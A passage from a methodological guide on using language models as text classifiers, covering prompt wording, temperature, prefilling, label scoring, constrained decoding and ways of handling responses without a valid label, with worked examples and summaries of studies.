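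Lim and Lim's three examples matched the requested format exactly, and they did less harm but also helped little on average. With letters, the share of responses in the label set rose from 51.2% to 58.2%, which was not statistically significant. Individual models changed much more, in both directions. The Llama model that had scored 15% rose to 79%, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 97% to 80%. Examples are therefore worth testing when a particular model keeps failing, as long as each one ends in exactly the output the parser accepts.

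### One prompt in three versions

The first version is what a researcher might type into a chat window:

> Does this post support a conspiracy theory? Strange how the vaccine was ready before anybody had heard of the virus.

Nothing in it mentions labels or shows where the post ends. The model will probably reply with a paragraph, and it may address the writer of the post. The second version fixes the format:

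> The post begins on the next line.
> Strange how the vaccine was ready before anybody had heard of the virus.
> The post has ended.
> Does the post support a conspiracy theory? Using one word, answer Yes or No.

This should remove most preambles. It leaves the model without a good answer to an ambiguous or unfinished post, and it doesn't explain why anybody wants a judgement on offensive material. The third version adds both:

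> You are labelling social media posts for a research dataset. Judge the post and do not reply to it.
> Yes: the writer states or implies that a group secretly caused or is hiding something.
> No: the writer does not, or only reports, mocks or rejects such a claim.
> Unclear: the post is too short, incomplete or ambiguous to judge.
> The post begins on the next line.
> Strange how the vaccine was ready before anybody had heard of the virus.
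> The post has ended.
> Does the post support a conspiracy theory? Using one word, answer Yes, No or Unclear.

| Change | Version | Failure it addresses | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines marking the post | 2 | Replies to the post, requests for more text | Little, unless a post contains the same lines |
| Question after the post | 2 | Preambles, continuations of the post | Little |
| Exact labels and "using one word" | 2 | Preambles, explanations, invented labels | Forces a guess if no label fits |
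| Statement of the purpose | 3 | Refusals, replies to the post | Can shift the judgements |
| Definitions | 3 | Invented labels, inconsistent judgements | Can make the model too strict or too lenient |
| Unclear | 3 | "Cannot determine", "Mixed" | The model may overuse it |

The third version is not automatically the best. A strong model may never break the format with the second version, in which case the definitions are worth including only if they improve the labels.

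### Testing prompts without choosing a worse classifier

A development set is a sample of texts used only to compare prompts. It should come from the dataset being classified, and people should label it before any model does. A researcher who compares prompts by hallucination rate alone can choose the wrong one. In the abuse task, the wording with the fewest non-responses (13) also had GPT-3.5's lowest macro F1.

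Accuracy and F1 can also mislead if the calculation leaves out responses without a label. In *Beyond Prompting*, Llama-2's highest F1 with any direct wording was 0.69, but that wording got no verdict on 88% of the code samples, so the score was based on only 19 of the 154 responses.

Counting every missing label as an error avoids both traps. Suppose a researcher tests three prompts on 300 labelled posts:

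| Prompt | Out-of-label | Correct labels | Accuracy on labelled responses | Accuracy on all 300 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (3.0%) | 252 | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| B | 1 (0.3%) | 234 | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| C | 60 (20.0%) | 216 | 90.0% | 72.0% |

Responses under prompt B follow the format most often, and prompt C has the highest accuracy among responses that begin with an allowed label, but prompt A produces the largest number of correct labels. The parser can detect the nine failures under A, so they are easier to repair than the extra wrong labels under B. When conspiracy posts are rare, the researcher should also compare the share of them that is correctly labeled under each prompt, since a prompt that makes the model answer No to everything can still have high accuracy.

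A development set of a few hundred posts is usually too small to measure rare format failures. But checking the format doesn't require human labels, so the researcher can run the two or three best prompts on a few thousand unlabelled posts and count the out-of-label responses.

The winning prompt will tend to look better on the development set than it is, especially after many attempts, because some of its advantage is luck. The researcher should therefore freeze the wording and measure it once on texts that were not used to choose it. Saha and Edgcomb used 100 synthetic notes to develop each prompt and another 200 to evaluate it. Between the two stages, they also switched from the small Llama 3.2 to the much larger Llama 3.3. On the 200 notes for the self-injury task, the same frozen prompt was 65% accurate with the first model and 97.5% with the second. Changing the model can also make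 a prompt worse, so the researcher should test the frozen wording again whenever the model changes.

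## Choosing how the output is generated

The prompt influences how probable each first token is, and the generation settings determine what the software does with those probabilities. It can sample from them, always take the largest, compare only the ones that belong to labels, or block all the others. The right choice depends partly on whether a label is already the most likely first token. Suppose a model produces these probabilities for two posts:

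| First token | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "Unclear" | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One other token | 0.08 | 0 |

For post A, the labels have a total probability of 0.42, and the most likely token is "The", the start of a sentence. For post B, the labels total 0.85, and the most likely token is "Yes".

### Temperature

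A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At temperature 1, the probabilities are unchanged, and sampling starts outside the label set 58% of the time for post A. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability. The squared probabilities of the three labels add up to 0.1004 and those of the other tokens to 0.1764, so the chance of starting outside the label set is 0.1764 / 0.2768, or 64%. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse here because "The" is more likely than "Yes", and squaring increases the ratio between them.

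| Temperature | Post A, no label first | Post B, no label first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.01% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore helps only when a label ranks first. Most datasets contain both kinds of post. If 95% of posts resemble B and 5% resemble A, the hallucination rate is about 17% at temperature 1, 6% at 0.5, 4% at 0.2 and 5% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding fails on the same 5% of posts in every run, so repeating the request doesn't help.

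A higher temperature can reduce failures when the model's most likely opening is a refusal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put opinion-poll questions to chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Refusals became rarer as the temperature rose, but the answers became less consistent when the researchers shuffled the options. Sampling post A at temperature 1 produces some labels, but about a quarter of them are "No", although the model gives "Yes" three times the probability. Temperature 0 is therefore the better default for classification, with some other remedy for posts like A.

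### Length limits and stop sequences

A length limit can cut a preamble short, but it doesn't make the response begin with a label. In *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications*, Ahmed, Piovesan and colleagues (2024) asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to sort sentences from mobile network standards into Non-Security, Security and Undefined. They limited responses to three new tokens because each label is a single term. Some responses from Falcon and Mistral were just "Based on the" or "Understood. I will". On multiple-choice questions, they allowed one token, and some responses were "The" or "Which".

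The prefix rule would have rejected these responses at any length, but the short limit hid whether a label came next and whether a better parser could have found it. The limit may also have made the failures harder to attribute to particular models. The paper's error analysis lists Falcon and Mistral as the models that ignored the format in classification, while its results section lists Falcon and Llama 2.

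If the error analysis is correct, Llama 2 wrote only labels and was right 37.5% of the time. Mistral, which sometimes broke the format, was right 55.6% of the time. Neither result is impressive, because always answering Non-Security would have scored 55.2%.

A tight token limit can also cut a label off partway. "Unclear" may take two tokens and "Non-Security" three or more, depending on the model, and a line break or an asterisk before the label uses another. In a pilot, a limit of about 50 tokens lets the researcher see what the model writes after a preamble. If nothing useful follows the preamble, the main run can use a lower limit.

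In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) had four open models read abstracts of medical articles and answer yes or no to whether each article belonged in a review. They used the two answers as stop sequences, so generation ended as soon as either appeared, and set a limit of 256 tokens to stop endless repetition without interrupting a long answer. At most 0.03% of responses for any combination of dataset and prompt lacked a recognisable answer, and one of these ended with "I'd say: Maybe."

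Stopping at the first label prevents a response from containing both labels. But this method accepts a label anywhere in the text, so the 0.03% rate was not measured under the prefix rule. Stop sequences usually match characters instead of whole words. If these did, the "no" in "not" or "know" would have ended the response and been counted as an answer.

### Starting the reply for the model

Prefilling means writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The chat template places these words in the model's own turn, unlike an "Answer:" at the end of the prompt. If the reply to post A already begins with "Label:", the next token is unlikely to be "The". However, a prefill only changes the probabilities, so the model can still continue with "cannot be determined".

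In one of their setups, Proboszcz and Cichosz prefilled the reply with `{"included":`, which left only "true" or "false" for the model to write.

A prefill that ends with a space can make the usual token for "Yes" unlikely, because many models' vocabularies attach a space to the start of the following word. The software may also return the prefilled words along with the continuation, and the parser then has to remove them before applying the prefix rule. A prefill also skips the point where a refusal would normally begin, so it can suppress refusals without changing what caused them.

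### Scoring the labels

The software can also skip generation, read the probability of each label and return the most probable one, as Kasa and colleagues did with their fine-tuned models. For post A this gives "Yes". The hallucination rate is zero because this method can only return a label.

Labels of more than one token complicate the comparison. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Unclear" into "Un" and "clear", and the only other opening for post A is "Unfortunately", which also starts with the token "Un". "Un" has a probability of 0.10 and "clear" follows it one time in five, so the whole label has a probability of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Scoring only the first token would give "Unclear" 0.10, the same as "No".

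Multiplying has a drawback too, because each extra token lowers a label's score. A common correction, length normalisation, takes the *n*th root of the score for a label of *n* tokens. This can change the order of the labels even though the model is the same. For "Unclear", the corrected score is √0.02, or 0.14, which moves it above "No". Kasa and colleagues avoided the issue by replacing their labels with simpler words that they assumed were single tokens.

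Each label may also have several spellings, such as "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space, which are separate tokens. Proboszcz and Cichosz added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin each answer, ignoring capitals. They compared this kind of scoring with three ways of reading a written response, on 15 sets of abstracts:

| Output | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|
| One word | 0.228 |
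| JSON | 0.236 |
| A score from 0 to 5 written by the model | 0.257 |
| First-token probabilities, one word | 0.362 |
| First-token probabilities, prefilled JSON | 0.346 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a method ranks the relevant abstracts above the others. Random ranking scores about 0.19 here. Graded scores have an advantage on this measure because a plain yes or no can't rank one "yes" above another. The labels themselves hardly improved. With one of the prompts, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification, averaged 0.163 for labels taken from written words and 0.171 for labels taken from token probabilities. Scoring is most useful when the researcher wants to set a threshold or choose doubtful posts for human review.

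#### When the score and the written answer differ

Scoring assumes that the model would eventually write the label with the highest probability at the first position. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions. They took the most probable option letter at the first position, then let the model write a full response and used a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose. The classifier agreed with human labels on 99% of test responses.

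The two choices differed on 66.2% of the opinion questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first-token probabilities. Mixtral's two scores were almost the same, at 66.3% and 65.9%.

Preambles and refusals explain much of the gap. If a response will begin with "Sure", the option letters share the small remaining probability for the first token, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer that comes later. The smaller Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject when it generated text responses, but first-token scoring still chose an option for each.

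The format example in the prompt also distorted the scores. When it ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that written answers were generally more robust than first-token choices to changes in the question. The two were equally robust only for a Mistral model whose first-token choices matched its written answers.

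These are old models, and the disagreement should be small for any model that nearly always begins with a label. With single-token labels, scoring and greedy decoding give the same answer whenever a label is the most probable token. Researchers can check how often the two methods disagree by running both on a few hundred posts. They should also store the labels' total probability for each post, which is 0.85 for post B but only 0.42 for post A. A low total means the model was probably going to write something other than a label.

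### Constrained decoding

For a short list of labels, constrained decoding works as follows:

1. Before generation starts, the software turns the label set into a finite automaton, a map showing which tokens may follow each piece of text.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software applies a mask, which sets the probability of every token that the map doesn't permit to zero.
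4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1, and the decoding rule picks a token.
5. The software moves to the next point on the map and repeats the process. Once the label is complete, it permits only the token that ends the response.

If each label is a single token, the probabilities of the allowed labels for post A add up to 0.42. Dividing each probability by that total gives 0.714 for "Yes", 0.238 for "No" and 0.048 for "Unclear", so greedy decoding now always selects "Yes".

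Several free tools do this for models that run on the researcher's own computer. Dang and Ermon (2026) explain in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* that Outlines builds its automata from regular expressions, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, which can also describe nested structures. A regular expression is enough for three one-word labels.

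#### Labels of several tokens

If "Unclear" is two tokens, the map has three entries:

| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Yes", "No", "Un" |
| "Un" | "clear" |
| "Yes", "No" or "Unclear" | End of response |

This changes the probabilities for post A. The permitted first tokens are now "Yes" at 0.30, "No" at 0.10 and "Un" at 0.10, which are rescaled to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. After "Un", only "clear" is permitted, so sampling produces "Unclear" 20% of the time instead of 4.8%. Because the mask checks only the next token, it shifts the probability of "Unfortunately" to "Unclear".

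*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that several research groups have built decoding methods to correct this distortion, which is hard to do exactly for a large grammar. It is easy with three labels, because the software can compute and compare each label's full probability. Greedy decoding still gives "Yes" for post A. But if the most likely response were a refusal beginning "Unfortunately", greedy decoding with the mask would write "Unclear", and the refusal would look like a judgement that the post is ambiguous.

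#### Spaces, capitals and code fences

A mask that permits only one spelling of each label can reverse an answer. Suppose the 0.30 for "Yes" on post A is the sum of 0.08 for "Yes" and 0.22 for " yes", with a leading space and a lowercase "y". If the mask permits only the exact labels, "No" becomes the answer, with 0.10. The mask should therefore permit every spelling the parser accepts, and the parser can merge them afterwards.

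The same applies to JSON. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that models often wrapped their JSON in a code fence, which the parser rejected and the constraint prevented. When they asked Gemma 2 9B to answer school mathematics problems in JSON, their code could read only 0.2% of the unconstrained responses, and accuracy was 0%. With a constraint that also required a whole number, accuracy was 86.7%. Most of that gain must come from making the answers readable, since constraining a model's output doesn't teach it arithmetic. A more tolerant parser might have achieved much of the same gain.

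Masking one token at a time also assumes that the model generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and Dang and Ermon note that tokens which are valid separately can be invalid together. If the permitted outputs are "1." and ".1", a model that chooses the token at each position independently can produce "..". Their method samples only from the combinations that the automaton accepts. On a function-calling test, it raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% under greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% under sampling.

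### What a rate of zero can hide

With a correct mask and enough tokens to finish, every response is a label, so the hallucination rate is zero by construction, even for a model that chooses labels at random. In Schlicht and colleagues' examples with a placeholder instead of a post, neither YES nor NO was a likely first token, but a mask would have forced the model to output one of them.

Masking can also turn a refusal into a label. Suppose a model gives the first token of "I can't help with this" a probability of 0.97, "No" 0.028, and "Yes" and "Unclear" 0.001 each. After masking, "No" has a probability of 93%. The dataset now contains an apparently confident judgement that the post is harmless, although the three labels together had only 3% of the probability before masking. When refusals are more common on hateful posts, as they were for GPT-5, converting them all to "No" would make hate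 look rarer than it is.

Masking also increases the number of wrong labels. If the correct label for post A is No, sampling at temperature 1 gives these results:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| With a mask | 24% | 76% | 0% |

Accuracy has more than doubled, but so has the share of wrong labels, which no parser can detect. Storing the labels' total probability before masking gives some warning of these errors, so the researcher can send posts with a low total to a human reader.

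In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) argue that renormalising makes classifiers overconfident because it discards the probability of words that mean nearly the same as a label. If a model's first choice for a text is "thrilling" and the permitted labels are Joy and Sadness, the mask discards evidence for Joy. They tested two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, on Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels and on news-site comments whose toxicity people disagreed about. With standard masking, the Qwen model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.574 on the emotions and 0.482 on toxicity.

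Their alternative takes the 50 most probable tokens and adds each token's probability to the labels it resembles, weighted by the similarity between the internal representations of the token and the label. This reduced Qwen's error to 0.069 and 0.108. Macro F1 also rose by 0.02 to 0.04 across the two models and two datasets, so the method improved the answers themselves as well as making them less confident.

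Renormalising may not be the whole cause, because the experiment compares two complete scoring methods and instruction-tuned models are often overconfident even without a mask. The method would also do little for post A, where the competing tokens are "The" and "I", which resemble none of the labels. The 28 emotion labels, which include admiration, approval and pride, overlap far more than Yes, No and Unclear do. The researcher still shouldn't treat a masked model's probabilities as the chance of being right until they have compared them with human labels.

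### Whether constraints make answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions reduced models' ability to reason, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. They compared free answers, free answers converted to a format afterwards, instructions to use a format, and JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, models did significantly worse in JSON mode than when instructed to use JSON. But every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo on that task put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without reasoning first.

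Their later test of GPT-4o mini also suggests that the constraint was not the main problem. Accuracy on school mathematics was 94.6% with free text. It fell to 87.2% when the model was instructed to use a format, but only to 91.7% when the service enforced a full JSON schema, a description of the permitted fields and values. The results varied by several points between prompts.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by running the same prompt with and without a grammar. They tested 72 combinations of six open models, four formats and three subjects (mathematics, science and logic). Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the grammar lowered it by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 had one from the request alone and 3 from the grammar alone. Three of the four commercial models they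 tested lost almost no accuracy from the request.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with eleven open models, and they give a proof. Let *P* be the probability that a model writes the correct answer without a mask, and let *Z* be the share of probability that the mask keeps at each step towards that answer, multiplied together. With the mask, the probability of the correct answer is:

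*P*(correct, masked) = *P*(correct) / *Z*

Since *Z* can't exceed 1, the mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer. For post A, *Z* is 0.42, so if the correct label is Yes, the chance rises from 0.30 to 0.714. Under greedy decoding, the mask can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, because each token of the correct label was already the most probable one and remains so after the mask removes others.

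The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and that the mask permits the correct answer. It also counts any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. If a human reader or a lenient parser would have accepted "The post only reports the rumour, so no" as a correct answer, a mask that produces "Yes" makes the result worse.

These conditions help explain why grammars can still reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues applied their grammars to the whole visible response, including the reasoning, so a grammar could change the reasoning too. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points when they asked for XML and 59.4 points when a grammar enforced it. With JSON, enforcement didn't lower the model's average accuracy.

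For one-word labels, the evidence is more reassuring. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small models to classify film reviews as Positive or Negative, with and without a mask:

| What the mask permits | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (no mask) | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Only the two labels | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Only other words | 76.0% | 83.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

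Restricting the output to the two labels made almost no difference, probably because these models already wrote one of them nearly every time. In the last row, the prompt still specified Positive or Negative, but the mask allowed only words such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, so the mask and the prompt should use the same labels.

Tam and colleagues also found that JSON mode matched or improved accuracy on most classification tasks. They suggest this is because it restricts the possible answers, but that can't be the full explanation, since guaranteeing valid JSON doesn't restrict the label inside it. The case against constraints comes mainly from tasks where the model has to reason in the restricted format. A mask on a single label is unlikely to reduce accuracy much, and the more serious risk is that it hides refusals and doubtful answers.

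### Models that reason before answering

A mask that applies from the first token prevents a model from reasoning before it writes a label, so the constraint should apply only to the final answer. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest approach is to make two requests. The model reasons freely in the first, then gives the label under a constraint in the second, with its reasoning included in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues note that this nearly doubles the number of tokens.

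A JSON schema can hold the reasoning and the label in one response, with the reasoning field first. The order matters, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo results show. The reasoning must still be written in JSON, which some models handle badly. On the last-letters task, Llama 3 8B was right 2.0% of the time when it reasoned inside constrained JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned in plain text before a constrained answer. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with JSON reasoning (79.6%) than with plain-text reasoning (76.4%).

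The third option switches the constraint on partway through the response. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the model writes freely until it is about to end its reply or reaches a limit of 600 tokens. The software then makes it continue with a constrained answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests. On school mathematics, this raised Qwen3.5-2B's share of readable answers from 63.1% to 99.6%.

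Their experiments switched off the models' built-in thinking mode, in which a model writes a separate reasoning trace before its visible reply. Lee and colleagues did test that mode, and found that leaving the trace unconstrained and applying the grammar only to the reply recovered much of the accuracy lost to formatting. A researcher who runs a reasoning model locally should check that the software applies the mask only after the trace ends.

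With any of these methods, the label's probability depends on the reasoning before it. If the reasoning concludes that the post supports a conspiracy theory, "Yes" may have a probability close to 1 even when another run would have ended in "No". Several sampled runs give a better idea of that uncertainty than the label's probability in one run.

### What commercial services allow

Local models allow all of these methods, but commercial services offer only some of them. In the tests for *The Format Tax*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's service could enforce grammars for several formats, while constrained decoding for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast was available only for JSON. Proboszcz and Cichosz report that GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series with token probabilities at the time they wrote, so researchers could not score the labels with the company's newer models from that period. Services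 change these features often, so researchers should check the documentation for the exact model before planning a study that depends on one of them.

JSON with a schema is therefore the most widely available constraint. For a one-word classification, the schema needs a single required field whose value comes from a fixed list:

`{"type": "object", "properties": {"label": {"enum": ["Yes", "No", "Unclear"]}}, "required": ["label"], "additionalProperties": false}`

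The schema needs to list the allowed labels. If it defines the label only as a string, the model can write "Probably" or an entire refusal in the field and still produce valid JSON. A setting that guarantees valid JSON without a schema has the same weakness. Even with the list, a low token limit can cut the response off before the label is complete.

It is also worth testing whether the service enforces the schema. One way is to keep the prompt that asks for Yes, No or Unclear but list only an unrelated word, such as "zebra", in the schema. If any response contains "Yes", the service isn't enforcing the list.

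## Handling the responses that still have no label

Even with a good prompt, some responses may contain no label, and the researcher has to decide what to do with those texts. Every option, including leaving them out, involves an assumption about them.

| Treatment | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Retry the request | A label from a later attempt is as good as one from the first |
| Ask the model to correct itself | The extra message changes the format but not the judgement |
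| Read the label out with a second model | The response already answers the question |
| Send the text to a person | Human labels and model labels mean the same thing |
| Drop the text | The missing texts resemble the labelled ones |
| Count it as wrong | A missing label is as bad as a wrong one |
| Assign the negative or most common class | Nearly all the missing texts belong to that class |
| Recode it as Unclear | The model failed because the text was ambiguous |

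### Retrying the same request

At temperature 0, a retry usually repeats the failure because the most probable token is the same each time. Small differences still occur because parallel hardware doesn't always carry out its calculations in the same order. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. But a retry may change only the wording of a preamble, and it will rarely produce a label instead unless the two were almost equally likely.

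Retries are more useful when the model samples its answers, but researchers can't always control this. Five of the nine models Verma tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, don't accept a temperature setting and run at the provider's default.

Retrying at temperature 1 until a label appears has the same weakness as constrained decoding, because each label is as likely to be recorded as it is with a mask. For post A in the decoding examples, retrying would take an average of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts. For the model that began a refusal 97% of the time, it would take about 33 attempts on average and then usually record "No".

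Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, used such a loop with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They set the temperature to 0.1 and repeated each prompt until the output matched a label. At that temperature, post A would need about 19 attempts on average. The loop guaranteed a final hallucination rate of zero, but they don't report how often the first attempt failed.

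The labels could still be mostly wrong. On a task with two labels, Angry and Non-Angry, the three models were right only 15% to 20% of the time, while always answering Non-Angry would have scored 71%. Bucher and Martini attribute this to the task being specialised. But reversing every answer would have scored 80% to 85%, so a mix-up between the two labels seems at least as likely an explanation.

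### Asking the model to correct itself

A correction message gives the model a different input, so it can work even at temperature 0. Verma sent the validation error back after each failed attempt, allowing up to three retries. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts because it wrapped every record in a code fence. It succeeded on 240 of them at the first retry and on 451 in total. A paper that reported only the final failure rate of 5% would hide the model's complete failure to follow the original instruction.

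Verma never retried without the error message, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the message rather than the extra attempt. Other evidence is mixed. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), raw error output brought no improvement between four and eight calls, whereas structured feedback kept helping a Llama model up to six calls. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that silent retries worked better than error messages on search tasks, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. Neither study involved one-word labels, so a researcher should test retries with and without the error message on a sample of failures.

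The retry message should state the fault that needs fixing. The 24 Haiku cases that never succeeded all exceeded a length limit, but the first errors mentioned only unreadable JSON. In 23 of the 24, the model had one attempt left when it received the length error. For a classification task, the parser should first remove harmless formatting. The message can then be as simple as "Answer with one word: Yes, No or Unclear."

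A follow-up message asking the model for a label is also a new prompt, and it may change the model's judgement. The researcher can check this by sending the same message after a few hundred responses that already had labels. If many of those labels change, the corrected responses aren't comparable with the rest.

### Reading the answer out of the response

Some responses contain a clear answer that the parser missed. Trying a pattern first and using a second model only on what remains takes the least compute. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes this approach with a small Qwen model. The second model's prompt should include the response but not the original post, because otherwise the model may classify the post instead of extracting the answer from the response.

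A second model can't extract an allowed label from a response that doesn't contain one. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) tested extraction on responses in which models had to identify the species in a photograph. The best of three models extracted the answer 97.9% of the time and the worst 79.0%. But in 34.6% of the free-form responses, the species named was not on the list of labels, for example "Glaucous Gull" where the list had "Glaucous-winged Gull". A second model can also misjudge the answers it reads. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) replaced its model judge with fixed rules after a human check showed that the judge gave too much credit to multiple-choice answers.

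Civitarese and colleagues replaced each invented label with the most similar allowed label. To measure similarity, they converted the response and every allowed label into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This method suits a response like "preparing midnight snack", which is close to "snacking". It is dangerous when the model refuses to answer, because some label is always the nearest, so the refusal would be given a label too. Requiring a minimum similarity would reduce that risk.

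An allowed label inside a refusal may answer a different question. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) describes GPT-5 declining to rate a norm for a particular society and then offering a general estimate. The researchers didn't use those estimates. Similarly, in a response such as "I can't judge this writer, but claims like this are usually conspiracy theories, so yes", the "yes" is based on what such claims usually are rather than on a judgment of this writer.

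The same study shows why researchers should keep raw responses. A parsing fault had left all but 15.6% of 67,340 ratings blank, and the team could correct its results because it had saved every response.

A person can label the remaining cases by reading either the model's response or the original text. Reading the response recovers the model's own answer, which can fairly count towards its accuracy. A label based on the original text is the person's own, so it completes the dataset but gives no information about the model. The data should record who supplied each label. Researchers comparing models should apply the same human review to every model, since correcting only some models' responses by hand favours those models.

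### Accuracy with and without the missing labels

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 texts. It gives a label to 920 of them, and 828 of those labels are correct.

| Treatment of the other 80 | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 828 / 920 | 90.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 828 / 1,000 | 82.8% |
| Suppose all would have been correct | 908 / 1,000 | 90.8% |

The first figure, conditional accuracy, covers only the texts that received a label, and the second, strict accuracy, covers all texts. Strict accuracy equals conditional accuracy multiplied by coverage, the share of texts with a label, so here it is 0.900 × 0.92 = 0.828. The first and third figures are close here by coincidence.

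If the model had labelled all 80 remaining texts, its accuracy would have been between 82.8% and 90.8%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink as the sample grows. It would still be eight percentage points wide with 100,000 texts if 8% of them had no label.

The same reasoning applies to the share of texts in each class. If 300 of the 920 labels are Yes, the Yes share is 32.6% among the labelled texts. Among all 1,000 texts, it is 30.0% if none of the 80 unlabelled texts would have been labelled Yes and 38.0% if all of them would have been.

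With weaker models, the range can be very wide. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked models to predict how people had answered the US General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey (WVS). In one prompt, they requested a JSON response with a probability for every possible answer. The last column below is strict accuracy plus the share of invalid responses.

| Model and survey | Invalid responses | Conditional accuracy | Strict accuracy | Highest possible |
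|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSS | 57% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WVS | 85% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, WVS | 40% | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Conditional accuracy is not an upper bound, though Chen and colleagues call the conditional and strict figures "both bounds". The missing responses could have been more accurate than the valid ones, but they probably weren't. The 100-token limit, which is tight for ten probabilities in JSON, may have caused some of the failures.

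Dropping texts can also remove more data than the individual failure rates suggest. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified 65,294 software packages, and each failed on between 0.11% and 1.74% of them. The researchers discarded every package on which at least one model failed, which removed 2.70%. The failures hardly overlapped, so each additional model increased the number of packages discarded.

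### Filling in a class

Schäfer and colleagues assigned the negative class to their few failures, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues assigned the most common class. Both methods keep every text in the analysis. But in the example above, recording all 80 missing texts as No would set the share of Yes at 30.0%, the lowest possible value, even if some of those texts were really Yes. It would also credit the model with a correct answer for every missing text that really was a No.

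Assigning a random label is no better. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, describes choosing a random answer when a model gives none. With three labels, about 27 of the 80 random choices would be right, which would raise accuracy from 82.8% to 85.5% even though none of those labels came from the model.

Filled-in labels are more useful as a check on the main result. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excluded refusals and unreadable answers from its main analysis, then repeated the analysis with each of them replaced by the most common response to that item. If a conclusion holds under both treatments, the missing answers are less likely to be responsible for it.

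Recoding failures as Unclear can greatly inflate that label's share. If 40 of the 920 labelled texts are Unclear, the share is 4.3%, and adding the 80 failures raises it to 12.0%. The recoding is reasonable only for a response such as "The post is too short to judge".

A separate code, such as "No label", keeps the other failures apart. If Unclear posts already go to a human reviewer, posts with no label can join the same queue and keep their own code. The code also preserves information about the question. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), models gave valid answers 92.3% of the time on a qualitative scale but only 71.9% when asked for an exact exchange rate between two outcomes. The paper argues that a refusal is evidence about the measuring instrument and should not be dropped as a missing value.

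### When most of the missing texts belong to one class

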